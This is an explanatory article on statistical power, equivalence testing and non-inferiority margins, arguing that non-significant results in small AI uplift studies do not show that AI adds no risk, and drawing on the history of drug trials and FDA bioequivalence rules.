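# Statistical power and equivalence testing for claims that AI adds no risk

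## What a non-significant difference shows and what it leaves open

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. Equivalence testing is a way to show that any difference between two groups is too small to matter. Clinical researchers and drug regulators have used both ideas for decades. They now matter for artificial intelligence because developers and governments want to know whether AI systems make dangerous tasks easier. One way to find out is an uplift study, which gives an AI system to some people, withholds it from others and compares how the groups perform. The improvement that comes from access to the system is called uplift. Some of these studies find no statistically significant difference. For statistical reasons that apply in any field, that result doesn't by itself show that AI adds no risk, though readers often interpret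 it that way.

### A study that would usually miss a doubling

Suppose researchers recruit 150 people with no special training and randomly assign 75 to use the internet alone (the control group) and 75 to use the internet and an AI system. Everyone attempts the same difficult task and either completes it or fails. The study is imaginary, but a 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices was about this size. Suppose also that the true success rates, which the researchers cannot know, are 6 percent without AI and 12 percent with it.

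Two common ways to compare those rates are the risk difference, which subtracts them and gives 6 percentage points, and the risk ratio, which divides them and gives 2. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death, but here the outcome is success at the task.) The choice matters because the same difference can be a large or small relative increase, depending on the base rate, meaning the success rate in the control group. An increase of 6 points doubles a base rate of 6 percent but gives a risk ratio of only 1.12 when the base rate is 50 percent.

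Researchers usually start by assuming a null hypothesis, here that AI makes no difference, and reject it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a cut-off, alpha, which they fix in advance and usually set at 0.05. Alpha is also the false positive rate. With an alpha of 0.05, researchers will, in the long run, wrongly reject the null hypothesis in 5 percent of the cases where there is no difference.

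The opposite error is to miss a difference that exists. Its probability is beta, and power is one minus beta. In the imaginary study, with 75 people per group and success rates this low, the observed difference typically varies by about 4.7 points through chance alone (the standard error). To reach significance, it must be roughly 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 9.2 points. The true difference is only 6 points, so the estimate must exceed the true difference by 3.2 points, or 0.68 standard errors, by chance. That happens about 25 percent of the time, so the power is about 25 percent, and the researchers would miss a real doubling about 75 percent of the time (beta). Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, would have even lower power.

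Another measure of this weakness is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a chosen power, conventionally 80 percent. With 75 people per group and a base rate of 6 percent, AI would have to raise success to about 22 percent for the study to have that much power. Detecting the doubling from 6 to 12 percent with the same power would require about 356 people per group.

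### Why a high p-value is weak evidence of safety

In the imaginary study, we expect 4 or 5 successes without AI and 9 with it. Suppose the counts are 5 and 9. The p-value is 0.26, far from significant. With 5 successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference. Although the counts match the expected result, it would be easy to write that AI made no difference.

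Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that the calculation of a p-value assumes the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot show how likely that hypothesis is to be true. A high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The same data may be just as unsurprising, or less surprising, if there is an effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recommend testing other effect sizes in the same way as zero. In the imaginary study, the p-value is 0.26 for no difference and about 0.89 for a 6-point difference, so the non-significant result fits a doubling better than it fits no effect.

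Repeating this test for every possible effect size yields a confidence interval, the range of sizes that the test does not reject at a stated level. For 5 against 9 successes, the 95 percent interval runs from −3.9 to +14.6 points for the risk difference and from 0.63 to 5.1 for the risk ratio. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering people's success rate and with AI multiplying it by about five. Across many valid studies, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it. The interval also accounts only for chance error, and not for problems such as people breaking the study's rules.

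Even with high power, a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues point out that a study can have 90 percent power against some alternative, return a non-significant result, and still fit that alternative better than the null. For example, an effect that a study has 90 percent power to detect lies about 3.24 standard errors from zero. If the estimate lands at 1.7 standard errors, the p-value is a non-significant 0.09 for no effect and 0.12 for the alternative. Power is useful for planning a study, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is what should be used to interpret them. Power calculated afterwards from the observed effect adds nothing, since it is the p-value in another form. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, notes that a result with a p-value exactly at alpha has an "observed power"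 of 50 percent, whatever the size of the study.

Several non-significant studies do not together show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues show that five studies with a p-value of 0.10 each would all miss the usual cut-off, yet combining them by a standard method gives an overall p-value of 0.01.

### Reading an interval against a margin

To conclude that a difference is unimportant, researchers must first set a margin, the largest difference they would still accept as unimportant, before they see the data. Suppose the margin for the imaginary task is 5 percentage points. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the study has found an important difference. If the whole interval lies inside it, the study has found no important difference. If the interval includes values on both sides, there is too little information to tell.

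The table applies this reading to several invented studies of the same task.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value | Reading against a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 2,000 | 280 of 2,000 | +8.0 (+6.2 to +9.8) | below 0.001 | Important difference |
| 120 of 2,000 | 128 of 2,000 | +0.4 (−1.1 to +1.9) | 0.60 | No important difference |
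| 7 of 75 | 9 of 75 | +2.7 (−7.2 to +12.5) | 0.60 | Too little information |
| 600 of 10,000 | 700 of 10,000 | +1.0 (+0.3 to +1.7) | 0.004 | No important difference |
| 120 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 | +6.0 (+4.2 to +7.8) | below 0.001 | Too little information |

Two of these studies have the same p-value, 0.60, so they would look identical in a report that gave only p-values. The study with 2,000 people per group has an interval about 3 points wide that excludes anything near the margin, so the researchers can fairly say that AI made no important difference to success at this task. The study with 75 per group has an interval almost 20 points wide, which includes a gain more than twice the margin.

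A significant difference also doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. The effect in the study of 20,000 people is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. The study with 240 successes against 120 shows beyond reasonable doubt that AI helps, but not whether it helps by more than 5 points.

Tanboga makes a similar comparison with three invented drug trials, none of them significant, using the hazard ratio (roughly, the rate of bad events with the drug divided by the rate without it). The smallest worthwhile benefit is a 20 percent reduction, or a ratio of 0.80. A trial of 400 patients gives an interval from 0.52 to 1.18 and is inconclusive. A trial of 8,000 gives 0.87 to 1.04, which rules out a worthwhile benefit. A trial of 12,000 gives 0.93 to 1.03, and Tanboga classes it as "neutral" because it rules out important harm as well as important benefit. For AI misuse,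 usually only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that AI helps people with a dangerous task. That upper end has to be below the margin.

### How "not significant" turns into "no difference"

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) compare heart rates in two small groups and get a p-value of 0.28 in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a short guide for laboratory scientists published in PNAS in August 2026. They remark that it is very easy to imagine an article reporting that heart rate "did not differ". But if a difference of up to 3 beats per minute in either direction is unimportant, the result is inconclusive, because these data cannot show that the true difference is that small. With many more measurements and the same limits, another non-significant comparison does establish equivalence. They test for equivalence with a pair of one-sided tests, one against each limit.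 At the usual 5 percent level, this amounts to checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the limits, which is a slightly easier standard than using the 95 percent intervals in the table.

Tomek and colleagues suspect that the error persists despite decades of warnings because researchers often have good reason to show that an effect is absent or negligible, and the test they learned cannot do it. That seems right, especially for safety work, where people hope to find no effect. The wording also contributes to the error, because "no significant difference" sounds like "no difference worth mentioning" to a reader without statistical training. Someone who shortens the phrase for an abstract or a press release may not notice that its meaning has changed.

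Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4 to 8 percent openly consider that the study may have missed a real one. The first estimate depends on strict coding, which counted phrases such as "X did not predict Y" as errors, and the coders initially agreed on only 79 percent of statements. Earlier counts, some with looser criteria, ranged from 38 to 72 percent.

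A commentary on a medical meta-analysis, *Vitamin D status and tic disorder*, identifies a case where a non-significant difference was mistaken for no difference. The meta-analysis concluded that vitamin D levels did not differ among three subgroups of children with tic disorders, but it estimated the differences between subgroups at 3.84, 1.06 and 5.24. By comparison, it reported a difference of 6.64 between healthy children and children with tic disorders as real.

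More training may not be enough to prevent these misreadings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals understand these concepts. The studies found misreadings in every group, including among people with substantial statistical education. Showing effect estimates with intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but many remained.

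A non-significant result can be quite informative, depending on the study. *Evidence of lack of treatment efficacy derived from statistically non-significant results* (2023) examined 169 such results from clinical trials published in 2021 and compared how well the data fitted no effect and a clinically meaningful effect. In about half, the data were more than 100 times as likely under no effect as under a clinically meaningful one. The comparison covers only those two hypotheses, so smaller effects could still be present.

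### What a claim of no added risk asserts

Testing whether AI adds risk requires a definition of uplift, and definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad definition from the research organisation RAND, which covers any increase in human performance from access to AI, with a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which concerns bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants. The guidelines recommend a fixed form for reporting results that gives the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the study period. A claim that AI adds no risk needs the same details, but the bare statement omits most of them.

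The meaning of a non-significant difference depends on the comparison condition, which is hard to control. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, researchers often compare AI access with basic internet access. But search engines now include AI, and control participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after the session. Both shrink the measured difference. If a third of the control group in the imaginary study got the full benefit of AI this way, the control rate would rise from 6 to 8 percent, and the power to detect the remaining effect would fall from about 25 to 13 percent. Poor control of access therefore makes a reassuring result more likely. A study that compares a new model with an older one measures only the difference between them, so a null result is compatible with both models adding considerable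 risk.

A result for novices need not hold for people with relevant training or people who are good at getting answers out of AI systems. Averages can also hide differences between people that matter greatly for misuse. A rise from 6 to 12 percent could mean that everyone's chances doubled, or that one person in ten went from 6 to 66 percent while the rest gained nothing.

Conventions that suit one kind of claim can be wrong for another. *Principles and Guidelines* sets alpha at 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This is sensible when the claim is that AI helps, but it also makes a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely. In the imaginary study, the stricter cut-off lowers the power to about 6 percent, so researchers would miss the doubling about 94 times in 100. The paper also recommends reporting effect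 sizes with intervals and warns against underpowered designs, which reduces the problem if readers look at the interval and not just at whether the result is significant.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trial runs with volunteers, that seeking statistical power does not make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one unambiguous answer. This approach is reasonable for a study meant to teach researchers how people use these tools, and would probably produce more useful findings than another small trial with a p-value. But a developer who states that a model adds no risk has already given a yes-or-no answer, and supporting that answer requires a margin and an interval narrow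 enough to fit inside it.

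## From undersized negative trials to tests of equivalence, 1978 to 2001

### Trials too small to find large benefits

By the 1970s, medical journals had published many trials that found no significant difference between treatments. Doctors called these trials "negative" and often concluded that the treatment did not work. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 of these trials to find how large a benefit each could have detected.

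All 71 trials compared two groups of patients on an outcome, such as death, that either happened or didn't. Freiman and colleagues calculated each trial's power to detect a true relative improvement of 25 percent in the outcome, and then of 50 percent. They wanted power above 90 percent, but 67 of the trials fell short for the 25 percent improvement and 50 fell short for the 50 percent improvement. A lower standard makes little difference. Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report that only 5 of the trials had at least 80 percent power for the smaller improvement, and 22 for the larger.

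A trial needs many more patients to detect a smaller effect. Suppose 30 percent of patients die without the treatment. With the one-sided test at 0.05 that Freiman and colleagues used, a trial needs about 585 patients per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall to 22.5 percent, but only about 130 per group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent.

Freiman and colleagues also calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for the improvement in each trial. The interval included a 25 percent improvement in 57 of the 71 trials, and a 50 percent improvement in 34. The other 14 trials ruled out a 25 percent improvement, although only 4 of the 71 had more than 90 percent power to detect one. So at least ten trials looked too small on the power calculation but still gave a fairly clear answer, presumably because their patients did no better, or did worse, on the treatment. A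 power calculation cannot identify such trials because it does not use the trial's results.

The survey had been cited more than 700 times by 1994, but practice changed slowly. Moher and colleagues read all 383 randomized trials that three leading medical journals published in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. They classed 102 as negative and could calculate power for 70 of them. Only 16 percent of those 70 had 80 percent power to detect a 25 percent difference, and 36 percent had it for a 50 percent difference. These shares did not improve consistently over the years. None of the negative trials from 1975 reported a sample size calculation, compared with 16 of 37 in 1990. Only 20 of the 102 reports commented on whether the observed differences mattered clinically. Moher and colleagues add that differences of 25 and 50 percent may be very large by medical standards, so both surveys probably overstated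 the trials' ability to detect realistic effects.

### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995) gave the problem its best-known slogan in the title of a one-page note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to the word "negative" because it implies that a trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show one.

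Their example is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure. The researchers reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of a significant result. A trial of two identical treatments has the same chance when alpha is 0.05, so the test could hardly distinguish a worthwhile difference from none. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

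Altman and Bland also give an example of the harm this kind of misreading can do. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly of streptokinase, only five found a significant effect. When researchers combined the trials, they found a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Doctors took years to appreciate streptokinase's value, in part because most of the trials had not reached significance on their own.

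A failure to reject the null hypothesis has different consequences for a new treatment and for a suspected hazard. Doctors reasonably wait for positive evidence before adopting a treatment, so a small, inconclusive trial does not change their practice. If officials wait for positive evidence of harm before acting on a hazard, an inconclusive study leaves people exposed. Altman and Bland doubted that absence of evidence could justify inaction in such cases. Their examples, then in the news, included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) from cows. In March 1996, seven months after their note appeared, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new, fatal human brain disease.

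Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask whether anyone has studied the question. If there are data, the reader should look for an estimate of the size of the association, with its confidence interval. Nobody can prove that a link is absent, but researchers can seek evidence against it. Altman and Bland think the effort should depend on how serious the harm would be and how many people are exposed.

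### What zero events can rule out

An event's probability can be estimated with an interval even when the event has not happened. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) popularized a simple way to do this, now known as the rule of three. After zero events in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the probability of the event, the same in every trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no events in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a run of zeros would be very surprising. The upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

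(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

| Trials with no event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 12% |
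| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.2% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, and the error shrinks as n grows. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30. The last column is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 percent in the upper tail, which raises the numerator from 3 to about 3.7. Readers comparing two published bounds should check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

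Ten trials without an event are therefore compatible with an event that happens a quarter of the time. The rule holds for any repeated yes-or-no outcome, including an AI system's attempts at a task it has never completed. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) revisits, none of 167 patients had a reaction, compared with a known rate of 1.5 per 1,000. The upper bound is 1.8 percent, twelve times the known rate. If the new rate were the same as the known one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is no evidence of an improvement.

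Independence between trials matters. Three hundred attempts by ten people, thirty each, may carry little more information than ten attempts if each person tends to repeat the same mistake. The trials also have to resemble the cases people will later apply the bound to.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead for a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a description of beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. Even priors meant to express no particular belief can give different results. After zero events in 10 trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95 percent upper bound of 24 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 17 percent. The paper recommends using real prior knowledge and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead if someone later uses it as an estimate in another calculation.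 That warning is fair, since the simple bound of 26 percent is an upper limit and not a forecast. But when experts disagree about the prior, as they probably will for a new hazard, the simple bound has the advantage that anyone can check it.

### How regulators first tested generic drugs

Drug regulators needed a rule for deciding when two products had "no important difference", because the approval of generic drugs depends on it. According to the review *Bioequivalence*, public concern began in the early 1970s with poisonings from digoxin, a heart drug. A British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased how much of the drug patients absorbed from the same dose.

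A generic version therefore has to be bioequivalent to the original, meaning the body absorbs about the same amount of the drug at about the same rate. In the usual study, healthy volunteers take both products at different times, half in each order, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. This crossover design compares each volunteer's results on the two products. The main measures are the peak concentration and the area under the curve of concentration over time, which reflects total exposure. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* recounts that in the early days staff plotted the curves on special paper, cut them out and weighed them to measure the area.

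In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule known as the 80/20 rule, or the power approach. A generic drug passed if the ordinary test found no significant difference from the original at the 0.05 level and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a 20 percent difference. The power requirement was meant to stop companies from passing with tiny studies. The reasoning was that if a 20 percent difference had been real, the study would probably have found it. Many people still reason this way about non-significant results.

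Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, explained what was wrong with the power approach. Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, considered a study with 12 volunteers and a margin of 20 units in either direction. If the observed difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the generic passes. If the standard error is only 2, the same difference is significant and the generic fails, even though the more precise study gives better evidence that the true difference is well inside the margin. As the standard error approaches zero, the largest observed difference that can pass also approaches zero, so with perfect measurement a generic would pass only if it were identical to the original.

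The power approach can also be too lenient. Schuirmann calculated that the chance of passing a product at the edge of the margin can reach about 6 percent with 12 volunteers, 10 percent with 42 and 12 percent with 102, and that this maximum approaches 20 percent as studies get larger. Some users believed the limit was 5 percent, and others believed it was 20 percent. In very precise studies, a product at the edge of the margin almost never passes, but truly equivalent products fail as well. For example, when the standard error is one-sixteenth of the distance between the two limits, a product whose true difference is 60 percent of the margin has almost no chance of passing.

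### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative starts from a different null hypothesis, that the products differ by at least the margin. The company has to provide strong enough evidence against it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts in the drug, and not the statistician, set the margin before the study, for example from −20 to +20 units.
2. The analyst splits the null hypothesis in two. One part holds that the new product is lower than the original by 20 units or more, and the other that it is higher by 20 units or more.
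3. The analyst tests each part with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. This means dividing the distance from the observed difference to each limit by the standard error. For an observed difference d and standard error SE, the two test statistics are (d + 20)/SE and (20 − d)/SE.
4. If both statistics reach the critical value, which is 1.81 in a crossover study of 12 people, the analyst concludes that the products are equivalent. Otherwise the study has not shown equivalence, and a larger one might.

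For the study with a difference of 10 and a standard error of 2, the statistics are 30/2 = 15 and 10/2 = 5. Both exceed 1.81, so the product passes. With a standard error of 6, they are 30/6 = 5 and 10/6 = 1.67. The second is below 1.81, so the product fails. The study rules out that the new product is much lower than the original, but not that it is much higher.

Running two tests does not double the error rate, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both limits at once. If the products are not equivalent, only one part of the null hypothesis is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5 percent.

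The procedure always gives the same result as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The condition (20 − d)/SE ≥ 1.81 is the same as d + 1.81 × SE ≤ 20, and the other condition is the same as d − 1.81 × SE ≥ −20. Together they require the interval d ± 1.81 × SE to lie between −20 and 20. This interval leaves 5 percent in each tail, so it is a 90 percent interval even though the test has a 5 percent error rate. The statistician Wilfred Westlake had already recommended the rule in this form.

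The table compares the old and new rules for a 12-person study with a margin of 20 units. The first two rows are Schuirmann's examples, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Observed difference | Standard error | Power approach | 90% interval | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Pass | −0.9 to 20.9 | Fail |
| 10 | 2 | Fail (significant difference) | 6.4 to 13.6 | Pass |
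| 1 | 0.4 | Fail (significant difference) | 0.3 to 1.7 | Pass |
| 0 | 8 | Fail (estimated power below 80%) | −14.5 to 14.5 | Pass |

In the second and third rows, the products differ significantly and are also equivalent. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a test of difference and a test of equivalence can reject both null hypotheses, only one, or neither.

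Under the two one-sided tests, a company gains from a careful study, because noise widens the interval and makes failure more likely. By contrast, a company that wants to find "no significant difference" does best with a small, noisy study, and the power requirement only partly corrects for that. Schuirmann describes a study of 12 volunteers whose own measurements vary by about 25 percent from one occasion to the next. Even if the two products are identical, the study has slightly less than a 25 percent chance of showing equivalence. To improve its chances, the company has to pay for a larger or more precise study.

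Some statisticians wanted a test that would pass more products, and Hauck and Anderson had proposed one that is always more powerful than the two one-sided tests. Schuirmann found a serious flaw in it. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, there is almost no evidence against either part of the null hypothesis, yet the combined p-value is 0.04 and the product passes. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence. The same objection applies to any method that can give a reassuring result when the data are too poor to support one.

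### The limits of 80 and 125 percent

In July 1992 the FDA recommended the two one-sided tests for studies of generic drugs. According to the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means should usually fall between 80 and 125 percent. A geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the measurements and converting back.

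The limits of 80 and 125 percent are symmetrical as ratios, although they are not equally far from 100 percent. If the generic delivers 80 percent as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125 percent as much as the generic. On the logarithmic scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223. The older criterion of plus or minus 20 percent, which Schuirmann discusses, becomes −0.223 and +0.182 on that scale, so it allows a larger proportional difference when the generic delivers less drug than the original than when it delivers more.

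The FDA describes the limits as a clinical judgment that a product outside them should not reach the market. The figure of 80 percent does not come from a statistical argument. A statistical test can show whether a study has met the limits, but someone who knows the drug and its patients has to set them.

BEBAC's history includes example data for 12 volunteers, the smallest number allowed under the 2001 guidance. The generic averages about 3 percent more than the original. The difference is far from significant, but the study has only 46.4 percent estimated power to detect a 20 percent difference, so it fails the 80/20 rule. On the logarithmic scale, the same data give a ratio of 103.1 percent. The logarithm of this ratio is 0.031, with a standard error of 0.091, so the 90 percent interval runs from −0.135 to 0.197. This converts back to 87.4 to 121.7 percent, which is inside the limits,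 so the generic passes.

If the volunteers had varied just as much but the observed ratio had been 110 percent, the interval would have run from 93.2 to 129.8 percent. The generic would have failed, even though the difference would still not have been significant (p-value of about 0.32). Because the whole interval has to fit inside the limits, only products with an observed ratio between about 94 and 106 percent can pass at this level of precision. People sometimes misread the limits as permission for a generic to deliver 20 percent less drug than the original.

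Two products can have the same average and still differ for individual patients, so the 2001 guidance describes two further methods that compare how much the measurements vary as well as their averages. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2026) announced a replacement for that guidance in May 2026. The new version covers special methods for drugs whose blood levels vary greatly in the same person from one occasion to the next, and for drugs with a narrow range between too low and too high a dose.

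### Power calculated after the result

The FDA had dropped the power approach for generics, but the reasoning behind it remained common elsewhere. In 1994, Moher and colleagues recommended that reports of negative trials with no prior sample size calculation include one done afterwards, to show the trial's power to detect a clinically important difference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after a non-significant result. At least two journals had a policy of asking authors for such calculations.

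The most common version is observed power, the power to detect an effect exactly as large as the one observed. Common statistical software printed the figure automatically. Hoenig and Heisey prove that it is only the p-value in another form. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with normally distributed estimates, the conversion is:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.26 | 20% |
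| 0.60 | 8% |

For ordinary tests like this one, a non-significant result always comes with an observed power of about 50 percent or less, so nobody can argue that a result was non-significant despite high observed power. Higher observed power also means a smaller p-value, which is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, yet people who rely on observed power take it as stronger support for the null. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

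Researchers can calculate power before or after a study, as long as they choose the effect size by judging what would matter and don't take it from the data. The imaginary AI study, with 75 people per group, has about 25 percent power to detect a rise in success from 6 to 12 percent. That figure depends on the design and the assumed rates, not on the result. Observed power is calculated from the effect the study found, so it changes with the result. It is about 20 percent if the study ends with 5 successes in one group and 9 in the other, and about 8 percent if it ends with 7 and 9. Only the 25 percent figure describes how well the study could have detected a doubling.

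Like Greenland and colleagues, Hoenig and Heisey accept this kind of calculation for planning a study but not as evidence after the data are collected. In one of their examples, a study with about 97 percent power to detect an effect of 4 just misses significance, yet its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, which includes 4.

Others think the criticism of observed power can go too far. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) draws on earlier warnings that it does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. A 2024 commentary, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, defends the minimum detectable effect as a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a non-significant result, though not as good as the confidence interval.

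The accuracy of this guide depends on the power chosen. In another of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, the estimate is 1.4 with a standard error of 1, and the test is one-sided at 0.05. The study would have had 95 percent power to detect an effect of 3.29, which is close to the 95 percent upper confidence bound of 3.04. With the more usual 80 percent power, the detectable effect is only 2.49. Someone who reported that figure as the largest plausible effect would leave out values between 2.49 and 3.04 that are still compatible with the data. If the estimate had been zero, the upper bound would have been 1.64, but the detectable effect would still have been 2.49 because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

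Freiman and colleagues calculated power after the trials were over, but they did so for improvements of 25 and 50 percent that they had chosen themselves. This was a sound way to judge whether the trials were a fair test of the treatments. They used confidence intervals to find out which effects each trial had ruled out.

Hoenig and Heisey attribute the popularity of these calculations to how researchers learn statistics. Students practise testing the hypothesis of no difference so often that many never realize they could choose another one. When the question is whether a product or a pollutant is safe, wrongly concluding that there is no difference is often the more serious mistake. Hoenig and Heisey want regulators and researchers to ask each time which null hypothesis fits the decision.

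## How drug trials show that harm is no worse than a set limit

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, so regulators can compare blood levels and require the difference to be small in both directions. With a new drug, they have to compare what happens to patients, and usually only one direction matters, since nobody objects if the new drug works better. A non-inferiority trial tests the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than an existing one by at least a set margin. The drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the safe side of that margin, which is equivalent to passing one of the tests in the two one-sided tests procedure.

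The rules for these trials come largely from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on common guidelines. Under its statistics guideline, E9 (1998), which the FDA adopted as guidance, researchers should set the margin in the protocol and justify it on clinical grounds. They should not treat a non-significant difference as proof of non-inferiority. A company that claims its drug is as safe as another needs confirmatory evidence, just as it would for a claim about effectiveness.

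The E9 guideline recommends an alpha of 0.025 for one-sided tests, half the usual 0.05 for two-sided tests. In practice, researchers check the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval against the set limit. For a generic drug, only a 90 percent interval has to fall within the limits.

### How regulators build a margin

Researchers mostly use non-inferiority trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, such as when an existing drug already prevents strokes. Without a placebo group, the trial cannot show directly that the new drug works. Researchers have to infer this from earlier trials in which the existing drug, now the control, worked better than a placebo.

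The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two quantities. M1 is the whole effect that the control drug can be assumed to have in the new trial, compared with placebo. A new drug that is worse than the control by M1 may have no effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, perhaps because the new drug has fewer side effects. M2 cannot exceed M1 and is usually a fraction of it.

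The FDA's main example is a trial called SPORTIF V, which compared a new anticoagulant, ximelagatran, with warfarin in patients whose irregular heartbeat put them at risk of stroke. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with placebo. Together they put the risk of stroke and similar events with warfarin at 0.361 times the risk without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.248 to 0.527.
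2. The FDA took the end of the interval least favourable to warfarin, 0.527. On that figure, patients without warfarin have 1/0.527 = 1.898 times the risk of patients who take it. This is M1.
3. The new drug had to keep at least half of warfarin's effect. Ratios have to be halved on the logarithmic scale: ln(1.898) is 0.641, half of that is 0.320, and this converts back to 1.378. This is M2.
4. In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of patients on warfarin, with a 95 percent interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above M2, so the trial did not show non-inferiority.

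The two drugs did not differ significantly, but the interval also includes 1.898, so the trial could not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than taking nothing.

Reteplase, a heart attack drug, passed a similar test. Earlier trials showed that the control, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1 points (M1). The FDA required reteplase to keep half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points (M2) higher than streptokinase's. The trial did so, and the FDA approved the drug.

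M1 assumes that the control drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and a trial without a placebo group cannot test it. Care for heart attacks was improving and fewer patients were dying even without these drugs, so an absolute benefit of 2.1 points became less realistic over time. For later drugs of this type, the FDA set margins as risk ratios, which had proved more stable. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a drug prevents a quarter of treatment failures. It lowers the failure rate by 20 points if 80 percent of patients fail without it, but by only 5 points if 20 percent do. If a trial in the healthier patients used the 20-point margin from the sicker ones, a drug with no effect could pass.

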